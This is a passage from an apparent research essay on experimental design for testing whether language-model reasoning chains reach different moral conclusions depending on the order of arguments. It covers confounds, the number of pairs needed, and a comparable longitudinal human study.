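Different patterns of disagreement can produce the same average distance of 0.10. Every pair might disagree on about ten questions, or three-quarters of the pairs might agree on everything while the rest disagree on 40 questions. If all pairs are near 0.10, small differences keep growing but stay within a narrow range of views. If the distances cluster at 0 and 0.40, most pairs share an endpoint and the rest end in different basins.

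The average can also grow smoothly early on when no individual pair does. Suppose each pair stays at 0 until it jumps to 0.40. If 2.5% of pairs have jumped at the start, 5% after two steps, 10% after four and 20% after six, the averages are exactly those in the table, and the fitted exponent is still 0.35. The jumps in *Chaos in reason* suggest this could happen, so the researcher should plot every pair separately.

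The comparison groups help her to choose between the pictures. Suppose that two endpoints, where they exist, differ on 40 questions and attract equal numbers of unrelated chains:

| Pairs with reversed arguments | Pairs with different seeds only | Unrelated chains | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All near 0 | All near 0 | All near 0 | One endpoint |
| 75% near 0, 25% near 0.40 | 90% near 0, 10% near 0.40 | Half near 0, half near 0.40 | Two basins, with some chains near the border |
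| All near 0.10 | All near 0.10 | Half near 0.10, half near 0.40 | Chaos within each of two basins |
| All scattered around 0.40 | All scattered around 0.40 | All scattered around 0.40 | Chaos across one shared range of views |
| Still growing at the last step | Still growing at the last step | Still growing at the last step | Drift, or chains that are too short |

In the case with two basins, chance alone separates 10% of pairs and reversing the arguments separates 25%, so the order of the arguments accounts for the separation of roughly 15 pairs in 100. In both chaotic cases, pairs that differ only in their seeds end up as far apart as pairs with reversed arguments. The order would then have no special effect, and a change as small as a comma might separate pairs just as far.

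The number of pairs matters because borders may be rare. If only one pair in 20 crosses a border, an experiment with 20 pairs has a 36% chance of finding no crossings. With 100 pairs, the chance is about 0.6%. The researcher should also copy chains from many starting points, since a chain that begins far from any border could stay on the same side after every small change.

### Ways to get the wrong answer

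Even in a well-designed experiment, the endpoint might have little to do with values. A chain may end in relativism because a long conversation makes a model's tone more accommodating, much as open-ended conversations between Claude models end in gratitude. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that long conversations made several models more likely to respond safely to harmful requests, but with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic had the same effect. A perturbation experiment therefore needs control chains of the same length on a morally neutral topic, followed by the same questionnaire.

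Perez and colleagues compared models with and without the later training that makes them follow instructions, and found that this training also moved the endpoints for text length and difficulty. If models from one company all reach the same moral view, the company's training may therefore be the reason. Repeating the experiment with models from other companies would help test this, though agreement among them could also come from the human writing they learned from, which is much the same for all of them.

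Two chains can also agree for different reasons. When two models in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates gave the same verdict, they typically shared only about three of the five values they cited. In Marta's case, one chain might oppose factory farms because the animals suffer, and the other because it opposes any use of animals. Both would answer "yes" when asked whether to ban such farms, but they would disagree about a farm that kills its pigs painlessly after a good life. The questionnaire therefore needs cases like this, where the likely reasons lead to different answers.

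Questionnaires have another problem: a model's answers depend on the form of the question. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values that models show in short answers and those they show in long ones. Two chains might give the same questionnaire answers but write very different essays about the same dilemma. To guard against this, the researcher can have judges score longer answers without knowing which chain wrote them. Human judges should check at least some of the scores. In Drucker and Mahowald's study, five human judges accepted an average of 32% of a sample of counterexamples, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same sample.

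*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people a set of values and tracked those values through repeated conversations. By the stricter of two measures, values drifted in only 1.9% of the people GPT-4o simulated. But the study used a coarse five-point scale, which can hide change. It also compared each person's first two conversations with the whole history, including those two, so a late change would have had little effect on the result. Comparing the first few conversations with the last few would be a better test.

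How much earlier text the model can see may bias the result in either direction. When Kaplanski kept only the last 12,000 characters, at most 36% of runs left their original cluster after an inserted passage and were still outside it at the end. When he kept everything, 75% to 80% did so for passages of 1,500 tokens. A run with limited memory may seem to recover from a change only because the model can no longer see the changed text, while with full memory the change may seem to last only because the model rereads that text at every step.

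The researcher can separate these effects by deleting the changed passage from both chains after, say, 20 steps, while keeping the principles that each chain has written down. If the chains then converge, the model was responding only to the passage in its context. If they stay apart, the change has affected the principles the model now uses to judge new arguments, which is closer to what happened to Marta.

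Finally, the chains may be too short. In Kaplanski's runs, some medium-sized passages seemed to have more lasting effects than larger ones, but this oddity shrank by 73% when he continued the runs for another 50 steps. Four rounds of debate, or even 30 steps, are few compared with the hundreds of arguments a person might consider. A simple check is to run the chains twice as long and see whether the distances keep the same level and clusters.

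### What the runs could show about people

A careful experiment of this kind could prove that a reasoner who uses human arguments can be path dependent. It would do so if swapping two arguments reliably led a model to adopt a different moral theory and the difference lasted for hundreds of steps. The experiment could also suggest causes to look for in people, such as a preference for simple principles or a habit of rereading one's own earlier conclusions. In Shimao and colleagues' committees, for example, discussions diverged more slowly when the agents could see only the last three arguments instead of the last 15.

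Such runs would be direct evidence about the practical proposal to use an AI to work out what Marta would value after long reflection. The simulation's sensitivity would matter whatever the real Marta is like. If its answer changed with the formatting of the prompt, we could hardly treat it as representing her idealized values.

The runs can't show how often real people would diverge. A model doesn't visit a farm, lose a friend over politics or have to live by its conclusions. It may also fail in ways that people wouldn't. Drucker and Mahowald point out that philosophers have improved their definitions over long periods, while the models stopped improving after two rounds. Competent reasoners might still converge even if incompetent ones don't.

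Since nobody can copy a person, a matching human study would have to randomly assign many people to hear the two arguments in one order or the other, give both groups the same arguments afterward, and survey them for years. Weekly sessions for two years would provide about 100 steps. Kaplanski suggests that studies of how AI conversations influence people should compare a targeted conversation with a general one on the same topic, small talk on another topic, and no conversation. The same comparisons would be useful here, since two years of weekly discussion could change people's values regardless of the arguments' order.

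The study would need to be large. Suppose 50% of people who hear the argument from existence first end up opposed to eating meat, compared with 55% of those who hear the argument from pain first. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need about 1,560 people in each group at the end. If a third drop out, she would need to start with about 2,350 in each.

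Even then, comparing groups could miss the kind of sensitivity that matters most. Suppose reversing the arguments would lead 20 people in every 100 to give up meat and another 20 to keep eating meat they would otherwise have given up. Both groups would end with the same number of vegetarians, so the study would find no effect, even though the order had decided the outcome for 40 people in 100. With a model, the researcher can compare each chain with its own copy and count all 40.
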